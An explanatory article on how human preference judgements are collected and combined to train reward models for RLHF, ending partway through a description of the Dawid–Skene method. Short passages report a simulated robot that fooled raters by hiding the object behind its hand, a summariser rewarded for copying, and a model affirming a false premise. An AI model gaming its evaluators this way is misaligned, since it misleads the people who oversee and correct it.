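# Aggregating human judgements to steer language model outputs toward preferred qualities

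## How people's judgements come to shape a model's answers

A language model is a program that writes text, and developers can change what it writes by asking people which of its answers they like. Many people judge many answers, a formula combines their judgements into a score, and the developers adjust the model until it more often writes answers that score well. The best-known form of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) described RLHF as the primary strategy by which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google made their models more capable and controllable. By late 2026, developers also use newer kinds of training, including a separate method for tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human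 Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision, treats RLHF as one of several training stages, concerned largely with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

### What a model does with a prompt

A prompt is the text a user types in. The model takes it as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer ends. Because each pick is random, the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. The number of possible answers grows very fast with length. With only three plausible tokens at each of ten steps, there are already 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible answers.

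*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods, explains that developers can also aim for the single most likely sequence. But the most likely text need not be a good answer, or an answer at all. In its first training, a model learns to continue text from the internet, where many things besides an answer can follow a question. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only that first training, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling law and some facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which also had the later training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

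OpenAI's GPT-3 had the same defect. The company put the cause plainly in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022): GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word, which is a different job from doing what the user wants. When Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. Their steered version, InstructGPT, wrote the story. (They picked the prompt to show the contrast, though not the outputs.)

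### Why nobody can write the formula

A program can use a formula to score answers to sums, but no formula exists for "helpful", "engaging" or "well written", so people have to judge those qualities. Lambert imagines a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply briskly tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Another sympathises first, then suggests a single practice run, one or two points to get across, and rest. The advice is nearly the same, but many readers would prefer the warmer reply and some would find it cloying. Counting words or facts won't settle which readers are right.

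Researchers have still tried to score text by counting. ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, checks how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. According to *Bridging the Gap*, such measures often track human opinion poorly, partly because people can say the same thing in many ways. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) compared two models that summarised Reddit posts. The model that learned from human judgements averaged 11.2 on ROUGE, and the one that learned by imitating human summaries averaged 11.9, but raters preferred the lower-scoring model's summary on 97% of the posts.

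Even when someone can write a formula for the goal, using human judgements may be quicker. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for the same trick. The formula worked, but they considered the resulting backflip a lot less elegant.

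### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose a user asks why we have leap years. This example and its numbers are invented. The developers have already trained the model to answer questions by showing it worked examples, and they now have it generate two answers. Answer A reads: "The Earth takes about 365¼ days to go round the Sun, so the calendar adds a day in years that divide by four. Century years are an exception unless they divide by 400." Answer B reads: "Imagine a runner who finishes every lap six hours late. After four laps she is a whole day behind, so we give her the day back: every fourth year, without fail, February gets a 29th."

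Five raters read two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and each judges which is better. This kind of judgement is called a pairwise comparison, and a rater is anyone who judges a model's outputs, whether a paid annotator, an expert or an ordinary user. Four of the raters choose B, which is vivid and quick to grasp, and the fifth chooses A.

Five votes on one pair of answers are little help in judging answers to other prompts, and no company could pay people to judge every answer its model will write. So the developers gather thousands of comparisons on many prompts and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes any prompt and answer and returns a number. Training adjusts the reward model until it tends to score the answers raters chose above the ones they rejected. It might give B a score of 2.1 and A a score of 0.7. Only the difference between the scores matters,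 and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model converts a difference of 1.4 into a probability of about 80% that a rater prefers B.

Next the developers change the model that writes the answers. It answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm (traditionally reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward) adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it began. Perhaps 30 in 100 answers to the leap-year question were written in the manner of B before the change, and 60 in 100 are afterwards. The model uses the same internal numbers for every prompt, so the change spreads to other topics. Answers about tides and eclipses may also start to mention runners and finishing lines, even though nobody voted on answers to those questions.

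The developers then test the new model against the old one. They have both models answer prompts that were not used in training, and ask raters to choose the answer they prefer without telling them which model wrote which. If the raters prefer the new model's answer on 130 of 200 prompts, its win rate is 65%. The reward model's scores cannot replace this test, because the training pushed those scores up. If the result is good, the developers can collect comparisons on the new model's answers and repeat the process.

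People make choices throughout the procedure, even though it looks mechanical. Conitzer and colleagues ask which humans judge the outputs, what criteria they use, how their judgements are combined, and how their stated judgements relate to their actual preferences. In the leap-year example, the fifth rater's dissent only makes the gap between two scores somewhat smaller.

### A short history

Before the method was applied to chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train programs for goals that people can recognise but cannot specify or demonstrate. They worked with Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. The researchers fitted a reward function to these choices and trained the program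 to maximise it. The approach was practical because people had to judge less than 1% of what the program did.

Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied it to text. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, short passages from books to continue, and raters picked the best of four continuations. Once the model had been trained on 5,000 of these choices, raters preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for "positive and happy" writing and 86% of the time for vivid description. Summarizing was harder, and after 60,000 judgements the model mostly copied whole sentences from its source.

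Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to summaries with a larger and better set of comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries of their steered model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was not trained on human judgements, the figure was 43%. Some of the steered model's success came from length, since raters tended to like longer summaries. After a correction for length, a steered model with 6.7 billion parameters still won about 65% of its comparisons with human writers. All the human judgements used in training concerned Reddit posts, but raters also scored the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries of news articles above human-written ones when length was held equal, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize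 with human feedback*.

Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from a single task to a general assistant. They hired about 40 contractors and drew most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers, who asked for stories, ideas, rewrites and answers to questions. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points. When GPT-3's prompt began with a few worked examples to help it follow instructions, raters preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. This second comparison is fairer, because a good prompt takes little effort to add. Raters also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

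To test whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of its own 40 judges, Ouyang and colleagues brought in raters who had contributed no training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the judges did. They came from the same two hiring firms, though, so the result is stronger evidence about new individuals than about new kinds of people.

RLHF became famous with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Lambert recalls that many companies doubted for a while that they needed it and thought imitating good answers would be enough. From 2023, developers could also use direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Most innovation today is in the newest methods, which are for answers that a program can verify, but they build on the same techniques.

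### Aggregate accuracy, factual accuracy and perceived quality

"Accuracy" can mean two different things in this subject. Aggregate accuracy is how often the combined score predicts which answer the group of raters chooses. Factual accuracy is whether an answer is true, regardless of whether people like it. Both differ from perceived quality, which is how good an answer seems to its reader.

Answer B on leap years shows that a reward model's score can match the group's choice even when the chosen answer is wrong. The reward model scored B above A and the group chose B, so the score counts as right on this pair. But B is wrong, because 1900 is divisible by four and had no 29 February. Four readers thought B was the better answer, while the fifth, who happened to remember about 1900, thought it was poor. The accuracy calculation would not detect the mistake, and a reward model that put the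 correct answer first would have lower aggregate accuracy on this pair.

The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of raters whose judgements they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other raters 69.6% of the time. These accuracies are better than they sound, because the raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Most comparisons had a single rater, so the percentages measure how well a score predicts individual choices, which is harder than predicting a majority's choice. They don't measure whether the preferred answers were true.

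The researchers needed separate tests to measure truthfulness, and InstructGPT did well on them. It gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. In tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the text supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Steering by preference can therefore also improve factual accuracy, but it does not do so reliably. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 produced obvious nonsense about smelly feet, while InstructGPT produced a composed paragraph in which "some experts" held that a sock helps the brain out of its meditative state. InstructGPT did add that no hard scientific evidence supported the idea, but a hurried reader could still think the experts exist. Ouyang and colleagues suspect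 that the training data contained too few questions with false premises.

The summaries that Ziegler and colleagues' model copied from its sources had a different problem. Raters preferred them to human-written summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, and they were mostly accurate, since a sentence copied whole usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate. But they had wanted a model that summarises, and they concluded that the raters had judged something other than the quality they intended. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying, which is quick to check.

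Sometimes the raters cannot see the fault. In the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which let the raters judge depth.

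## Whom to ask, what to ask and how many judgements to collect

The white lines exposed the robot's trick by changing what the raters could see. Before training anything, developers also choose who the raters are, what question they answer, what form the answer takes and how many people look at each pair. Mistakes in these choices are hard to repair later, since a reward model can learn only from what the raters recorded.

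### The raters

Crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, are the quickest to find. A developer can hire thousands of them, and they are probably more like ordinary users than the developer's own staff. But few stay long enough to learn detailed guidelines. Trained raters learn the guidelines and apply them consistently from week to week, though there are fewer of them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, reports that fewer than 20 trained raters produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week. Each comparison took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. At those rates, 10,000 comparisons take about a month and cost $1,000 to $7,000.

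Choosing and checking comparisons carefully can matter more than collecting more of them. When the Skywork team added 12 million unchecked pairs to its starting set, the reward model hardly improved, but it improved steadily when the team added pairs checked by people and, later, by programs guided by people's judgements.

Meta reached a similar view while building chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) used trained raters' choices as their main signal, although they could also use reactions from millions of users. Data on user behaviour stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas they could control the quality and mix of the raters' comparisons. They also kept the raters' guidelines nearly constant so that judgements from different months would remain comparable.

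Experts are worth paying for when ordinary readers cannot see what is wrong with an answer. A rater who doesn't know that 1900 was not a leap year has no reason to mark down an answer that assumes it was, and a rater without the relevant training can likewise miss a wrong drug dose or a gap in a proof. Expertise is less clearly an advantage in judging whether people will enjoy an answer, because experts and ordinary readers can want different things from prose.

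Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest deciding whom to ask by how subjective the task is. If raters count how often a name appears in a document, any disagreement means someone made a mistake. If they sort photographs into categories, good guidelines settle most cases but leave some doubtful. If they judge whether a remark is sexist, they have to draw on their own experience and beliefs, so disagreement carries information about the population and the choice of raters matters a great deal. For tasks like this, training raters until they agree can do harm. Kraus and Kroll cite researchers who classified television violence under very strict definitions, and whose raters agreed well but put the comedy show *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

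For questions like these, a developer may want a sample of the population. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a company that finds participants for online studies. Each person filled in a survey and then held up to six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something related to their values and two about something controversial. This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants took 70 minutes on average and were paid £9 an hour, or roughly £16,000 in total. In Britain and the United States, Kirk and colleagues matched their samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate the sample. They gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good,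 because they wanted people to use their own standards.

They then tested how much the choice of raters matters. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the British and American samples, used each group's average ratings to choose one model for everybody, and measured how well that model suited the wider population. Smaller groups more often chose a model that suited people less well. In the American sample, groups of 100 men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 white participants did slightly better than mixed groups by the population average, but their choices left non-white participants worse off.

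Even PRISM samples English speakers who do paid tasks online, and it leans towards white, Western and educated people. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so the ratings are poor evidence of what people think of long answers.

Matching the sample to the population makes the overall results more representative, but it gives a developer almost no help in predicting how any one person will choose. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes a study in which 23,707 people in Britain and the United States talked to two unnamed models at a time and compared them. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of how people judged. But small differences between groups add up over thousands of votes, and several models ranked three or four places higher in one country than in the other.

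### The wording of the question

A developer can ask raters which answer is better overall, or ask them to rate named qualities separately. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) did both. Its raters scored each of two answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and then chose between them. The resulting reward models were tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A model's score is the percentage of prompts on which it rates the better answer higher, averaged over four categories of task. A reward model trained only on the ratings for helpfulness, a broad quality, did at least as well as one trained on all five ratings, scoring 93.0 against 92.4.

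One reason may be that people do not judge each quality independently. HUMAINE participants compared the models on task performance, communication style, smoothness of interaction and trust, and named an overall winner. Prolific found that a single factor explained 65% of the variation in the five replies. Someone who likes a model tends to rate it higher on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. Still, in about 17% of decisive votes, at least one of the four ratings contradicted the overall choice. A person might trust one model more but pick the other because it was friendlier. A developer who cares about factual accuracy will want to find those votes, which is impossible if participants only name an overall winner.

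Wording also matters because people read the same word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another easy to act on. These raters may vote differently even if their tastes are identical. A clearer question would help, but more raters would not. Meta's raters always answered two narrow questions about common faults: whether the character had refused for no good reason, and whether the reply was a recurring stock phrase. Kraus and Kroll recommend a small trial before the main study. Researchers should rewrite the instructions if raters disagree because they are unclear, but accept disagreement that arises because the task calls for personal judgement.

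Raters can also predict other people's votes. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate, for 150 pairs of answers, how many out of ten people would prefer each answer. A rater who likes answer A can still reply that only two in ten would agree, which a simple vote can't express. The averaged estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with an existing reward model's scores for prompts with one correct answer, and 0.57 for prompts with several. Reward models seem to learn least from single votes where opinion is most divided, although this comparison relies on three people's guesses about what strangers would prefer.

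### The form of the answer

Pairwise comparison is popular because it is easy for raters. They don't have to decide what a 7 out of 10 means or remember what they gave a 7 yesterday. But each vote records only which answer the rater preferred, so a pair that divides raters can get the same label as a pair in which one answer is dreadful.

Kirk and colleagues used a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. They argued that a slider captures how strongly people feel, and that researchers can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse. They also conceded that a slider takes more thought, adds noise and makes different people's answers harder to compare, since one person's 80 may be another's 60.

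Turning ratings into rankings loses information, because two answers can both deserve a 3 while one is still preferable. Wang and colleagues found that their raters consistently favoured one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. In early trials, they also found that preferences derived from separate ratings were poor data for training on comparisons.

The researchers collected both ratings and pairwise choices for the same prompts and answers so that they could compare the two formats fairly. For the choices, annotators had six graded options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and a seventh for pairs in which neither answer was usable. A reward model trained only on which answer won scored 91.5 on RewardBench. Giving "much better" three times the weight of "slightly better" raised the score to 92.7, close to the 93.0 of a model trained on helpfulness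 ratings. Requiring a wider gap between the two answers' scores for stronger preferences instead left the result at 91.5. A model trained first on ratings and then on weighted choices did best, at 93.7.

So the choice between ratings and comparisons mattered less than keeping the strength of each preference. Developers have sometimes discarded that information. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama team collected four grades of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the rest when training Llama 3.

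Liu and colleagues propose treating each grade as an estimate of how the population would vote. The guidelines would define "slightly better" as meaning that 75% of people prefer the answer. Their argument for finer grades assumes that the labels match, on average, the population's true split. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A. If raters can say only A or B (1 or 0), then 80% of labels are 1 and 20% are 0. If they can also call a tie (0.5), then 60% could say A and 40% could call a tie, and the average is still 0.8. But the variance of a single label falls from 0.16 to 0.06, so a label is typically closer to the true split.

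In their experiment, a small Llama model that learned from winner-only labels reached 76.7% on RewardBench. Adding a tie option raised this to 80.2%, and five grades raised it to 81.0%. A small Gemma model went from 82.4% to 85.8% with three grades and gained nothing more from five. On new pairs of the same kind as the training data, the differences were under one percentage point. However, the researchers generated the labels from another reward model's scores instead of collecting them from people, and did so in a way that guaranteed that their assumption held. The experiment therefore shows how much fine grades help if raters use them as intended.

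Raters may call a tie to avoid choosing between two answers. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option for this reason, and to make people look harder for differences. Prolific's data give the concern some support, since a person's past behaviour helped predict whether they would pick a winner or call a tie. A tie therefore reflects the rater's habits as well as the two answers. Including ties in the training data also had uneven benefits. Liu and colleagues kept the number of training pairs fixed and made a quarter, half or three quarters of them ties. Accuracy rose slightly on familiar kinds of pair, but on RewardBench the change ranged from −1.2 to +1.7 points. When all the pairs were ties, the reward model learned nothing, because it could satisfy every label by giving all answers the same score.

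Raters can also write replies or give reasons for their choices. Meta's raters rewrote weak replies, and when both of a character's replies broke its instructions, they wrote one that followed them. A rewrite can show the model what a good answer looks like, which a comparison between two bad answers cannot do. The share of replies that broke instructions fell from 26.6% in an early version to 5.8% six versions later. Nie and colleagues credit much of this fall to the labelling and editing, though they did not isolate its effect. Written reasons were less useful for training. Wang and colleagues trained a model to explain its choice as human raters had, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench. The same kind of model scored 90.0 when trained on the choices alone. The reasons can still help people understand why an answer won.

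The order of answers on the screen needs attention in any format. Raters in the same study preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or raters may favour the answer they read last. Randomising the order keeps either cause from favouring one model.

### Whether people repeat their choices

All these formats rely on the rater having a preference to report, and a simple way to test this is to ask again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they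 had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

The sample was only 75 comparisons by ten people. Even if the comparisons were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 57% to 79%, and it is less certain still because each person's habits affect several comparisons. The scale also had a middle option, so some of the changes may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. Even so, the result led the researchers to test their reward model only on "much better" judgements.

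Suppose people who judge the same pair twice make the same choice 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, assume each person has a usual favourite in every pair and picks it with probability *p* on any given day. A person's two picks agree if both are the favourite or neither is, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This equals 0.68 when *p* is 0.8, so even a program given everyone's usual favourites would correctly predict a particular vote only 80% of the time.

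Prolific's researchers measured length, structure, hedging, flattery and other features of each HUMAINE conversation, and trained programs to predict which model the person would choose. Accuracy levelled off near 66%. They then gave a language model both conversations and the person's past reasoning and had it pick the winner, which raised accuracy by about one point. Sorting people into hidden types of voter did not improve accuracy. They also asked a language model to explain a set of choices and turned its explanations into new features to measure. The explanations sounded convincing, but when the researchers scored the features blind, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

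Prolific leaves open whether the other 34% is real preference that the programs cannot detect or inconsistency in people's choices, and it had not yet run the repeat study that could separate the two. If HUMAINE participants were as consistent as the ten people above, inconsistency would limit accuracy to about 80%, and the rest of the gap would come from something else. This estimate is only suggestive, because it applies a result from a small study to a large one on a different task. Prolific's own explanation is weaker. It thinks it is probably no coincidence that the 66% ceiling nearly equals the 65% of variation that one factor explains. But a share of variation and a rate of correct guesses are different quantities, and a coin toss would already guess correctly 50% of the time.

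### Preferences made up on the spot

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers have worked hard on combining people's answers without first checking that those answers are preferences. They draw on sixty years of survey research. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people's answers at different times were only weakly related. Many had no opinion but answered anyway. Later work showed that people often form a preference only when asked for one, using whatever the question brings to mind. For example, describing a treatment by its 90% survival rate rather than its 10% death rate changes what people choose.

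From this they distinguish four things that a recorded judgement can be. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference. A constructed preference is real at the moment but depends on the wording or the mood. A measurement artefact comes from a misread task, and a genuine preference holds up when the conditions change. They propose four checks to tell these apart:

- **Time:** show the same item again on another day.
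- **Framing:** put the same question in different words.
- **Order:** swap the two answers on the screen.
- **Related items:** see whether a rater takes a coherent position across several items about the same value.

The time check is the share of repeated items on which a rater gives the same answer. When there are two answers to choose between, choosing at random would give a share near one half. On a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. None of the checks can catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because that rater is consistent.

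They looked for such inconsistencies in PRISM, where some participants had rated the same reply more than once. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 44 cases, a person had rated an identical reply from the same model at least 15 points apart. The researchers judged 25 of these inconsistent cases to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. In the wider set of 683 repeated or nearly repeated items, about 20% were inconsistent. PRISM participants also saw up to four replies at a time, so the same greeting could have looked better or worse depending on the other replies shown.

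In their other dataset, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Across pairs of prompts with equivalent meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that raters' inconsistencies did not cancel out, because less consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing these raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect, but it does not show that the remaining raters were right. A rater who scores every dangerous request near 100 will look very consistent, because the scale leaves little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency produces a better reward model.

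They also consider whether the raters were just careless, but report that people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. They answer the objection that repeated questions cost too much by arguing that a small set of repeats is enough to be useful. If a developer repeats 200 items in a batch of 10,000, the extra cost is 2%, and the developer learns how far to trust the other judgements. They accept that people often do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Inconsistency is worst for unfamiliar questions, questions about values, and exchanges too bland for people to have a view.

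### One rater per pair or three

The usual way to guard against a careless or undecided rater is to ask more people about the same pair. Wang and colleagues sent each pair to three to five raters and kept the three most similar replies. They then dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those replies were far apart and the 22% whose replies averaged out to no preference. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Much of that rise was inevitable because they had removed the disagreement, so 0.49 is the better guide to how far people agreed.

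Nie and colleagues tested whether extra raters are worth paying for. They had three people independently judge pairs of replies from Meta's chat traffic for how engaging the replies were. They made three training sets from these judgements. The first contained only the pairs on which all three raters agreed, the second every label, including contradictory ones, and the third one randomly chosen label per pair. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it both against a single random label per pair and on unanimous pairs only.

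| Training labels | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| None of these (untrained baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training seemed to have achieved almost nothing when the models were scored against single labels, but the same models had clearly improved, by about four points, when scored against unanimous labels. A second type of reward model, which reads both replies together, rose from 67.1% to between 72.1% and 72.9% on the unanimous pairs. Models trained on one random label per pair did about as well as the others, so tripling the number of labels did not help training in this experiment.

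One label per pair can be enough for training because the model fits a pattern to thousands of pairs, so stray votes largely cancel out and the preferences that raters share remain. In a test, each stray vote counts as a mistake by the model, even when the model chose the reply that most people prefer.

Suppose a single rater picks the more popular reply 65% of the time, and training raises the rate at which the reward model picks it from 67% to 71%. The model and the rater agree when both pick the popular reply or both pick the other one. Before training, they agree on 0.67 × 0.65 + 0.33 × 0.35, or 55.1%, of pairs, and afterwards on 56.3%. The measured gain is therefore only 1.2 points instead of four, while chance alone typically moves a score on 1,000 pairs by about 1.6 points. Detecting the gain would take roughly eleven times as many pairs as it would with clean labels.

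Unanimous pairs are also easier, which is partly why even the untrained model did better on them. A test made only of such pairs does not measure how well the model does on pairs that people disagree about. A bias that most raters share, such as a preference for length, also will not cancel out in training. Nie and colleagues warn that their result concerns engagement, and that tasks that depend on factual precision may need stricter agreement.

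### What a majority can establish

A majority vote can be more reliable than one person's judgement. Suppose one answer in each pair is better, and each rater independently identifies it 60% of the time. The majority of three raters is right if all three are right, with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, or if exactly two are, with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, for a total of 64.8%. For any odd number *n* of raters, the probability is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(*n* − *k*) over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* raters from *n*. This gives about 68% for five raters and 75% for eleven.

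Adding raters improves accuracy slowly. Going from one rater to three triples the cost and adds five points, and the next eight raters add only about ten more. Keeping only the pairs on which all three raters agree gives more accurate labels, but it discards nearly three quarters of the pairs. Three such raters agree on 28% of pairs and are right on 77% of those.

The calculation assumes that raters are right more often than wrong. If each were right only 40% of the time, as may happen when the false answer is more persuasive, a majority of eleven would be right only about 25% of the time. The calculation also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that a common misconception leads everyone to the wrong answer on one pair in five, and that each rater is right 75% of the time on the other pairs. A single rater is then right 60% of the time overall, but a majority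 vote can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many raters there are. Four of the five people who judged the leap-year answers probably didn't make independent errors about 1900, since they had all learned the same simple rule at school.

Above all, there has to be a right answer. Liu and colleagues introduce their method with Francis Galton's report of a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Those guesses could be right or wrong because the ox's weight didn't depend on them. But if 60% of readers prefer a warm reply and 40% a brisk one, the minority have made no mistake, so it makes no sense to call readers "right 60% of the time". The same formula still gives the probability that a majority of eleven readers will side with the larger group, about 75%, but that doesn't make the warm reply correct or help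 those who wanted the brisk one.

Collecting more votes on a question of taste gives a better measure of how opinion divides. With a true split of 60 to 40, the typical error in the measured share is about 15 percentage points with eleven raters and 5 with a hundred. Few developers can afford a hundred votes on every pair, and a language model's guess at the split may be more accurate than a handful of real votes. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found one such guess about as accurate as the average of three to five people's labels. A single vote on a 60–40 question has an expected squared error of 0.24, which falls to 0.06 for the average of four votes. A model that is always 25 points off has almost the same squared error, 0.0625. But asking the model again helps little because it tends to give the same answer, whereas the human average gets closer to the true split as more people vote.

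## Combining noisy judgements into one score

When several people have voted on the same pair, a developer needs a rule for turning their votes into training data for a reward model. The standard rules assume, often wrongly, that raters share one idea of a good answer and disagree only because they make mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined pairs on which raters had disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two public sets of human judgements. Mistakes in an answer, which some raters missed or minded less, contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Differences of taste over length contributed to 38% and 44%. But the assumption suits questions that have a right answer and makes the arithmetic much easier to follow, so we assume it for now.

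### Averages, majorities and vote shares

The obvious way to combine ratings is to take their mean. If raters' errors are independent, the mean of four ratings has half the typical error of one. A single careless rating can still distort the mean. For example, scores of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 1 have a mean of 3.6, although four of the five raters gave at least 4. The median is 4 with or without the 1. When different people rate different answers, harsh and lenient raters can also skew the results, and developers can reduce this effect by first subtracting each rater's own average from their scores.

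Votes on pairs work the same way if a vote for an answer counts as 1 and a vote against it as 0. The mean is then that answer's share of the votes. This share is a soft label, and rounding it to 1 or 0 gives a majority label, also called a hard label. In the leap-year example, four of five raters chose B, so B's soft label is 0.8 and its majority label is 1. The majority label would also be 1 if only three had chosen B.

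*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes another way to make soft labels, by raising *e* to the power of each answer's vote count before taking shares. It lists this method beside the plain share, but the two behave very differently. A four-to-one vote gives the leading answer 95% instead of 80%, and an eight-to-two vote gives it 99.8%, although its plain share is still 80%.

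The share of raters who choose an answer is a sensible forecast of the next vote, but it can greatly understate the probability that the answer is better. Suppose each rater independently identifies the better of two answers 70% of the time, and seven out of ten choose A. The chance that the next rater will choose A is about 70%. But if the two answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that A is better are (0.7/0.3)⁷⁻³, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%.

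Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, found this underconfidence in practice. They used 39 sets of human labels with known correct answers, covering tasks such as labelling images and detecting toxic comments. Read as probabilities of being right, the vote shares were too low, differing from the true accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points. Adding raters does not fix this. In a large crowd where each rater is right 70% of the time, the vote share settles near 70%, even though the majority is almost always right.

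### Weighting raters by reliability

A majority vote counts careless and careful raters equally. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses A, and two who are right 60% of the time choose B. The odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, so A has an 80% chance of being better despite losing the vote. This is equivalent to weighting each vote by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the rater's accuracy. The careful rater's vote has a weight of 2.20, the other two have 0.41 each, and the vote of a rater who guesses at random would have a weight of zero.

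Developers rarely know how accurate each rater is, because they have no answer key. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate the raters' accuracies and the right answers together. Huang, Zong and colleagues apply this method to preference votes in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), with three possible true labels for each pair: A is better, B is better, or they tie.

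1. Start with a rough probability for each possible true label of each pair, such as its vote share.
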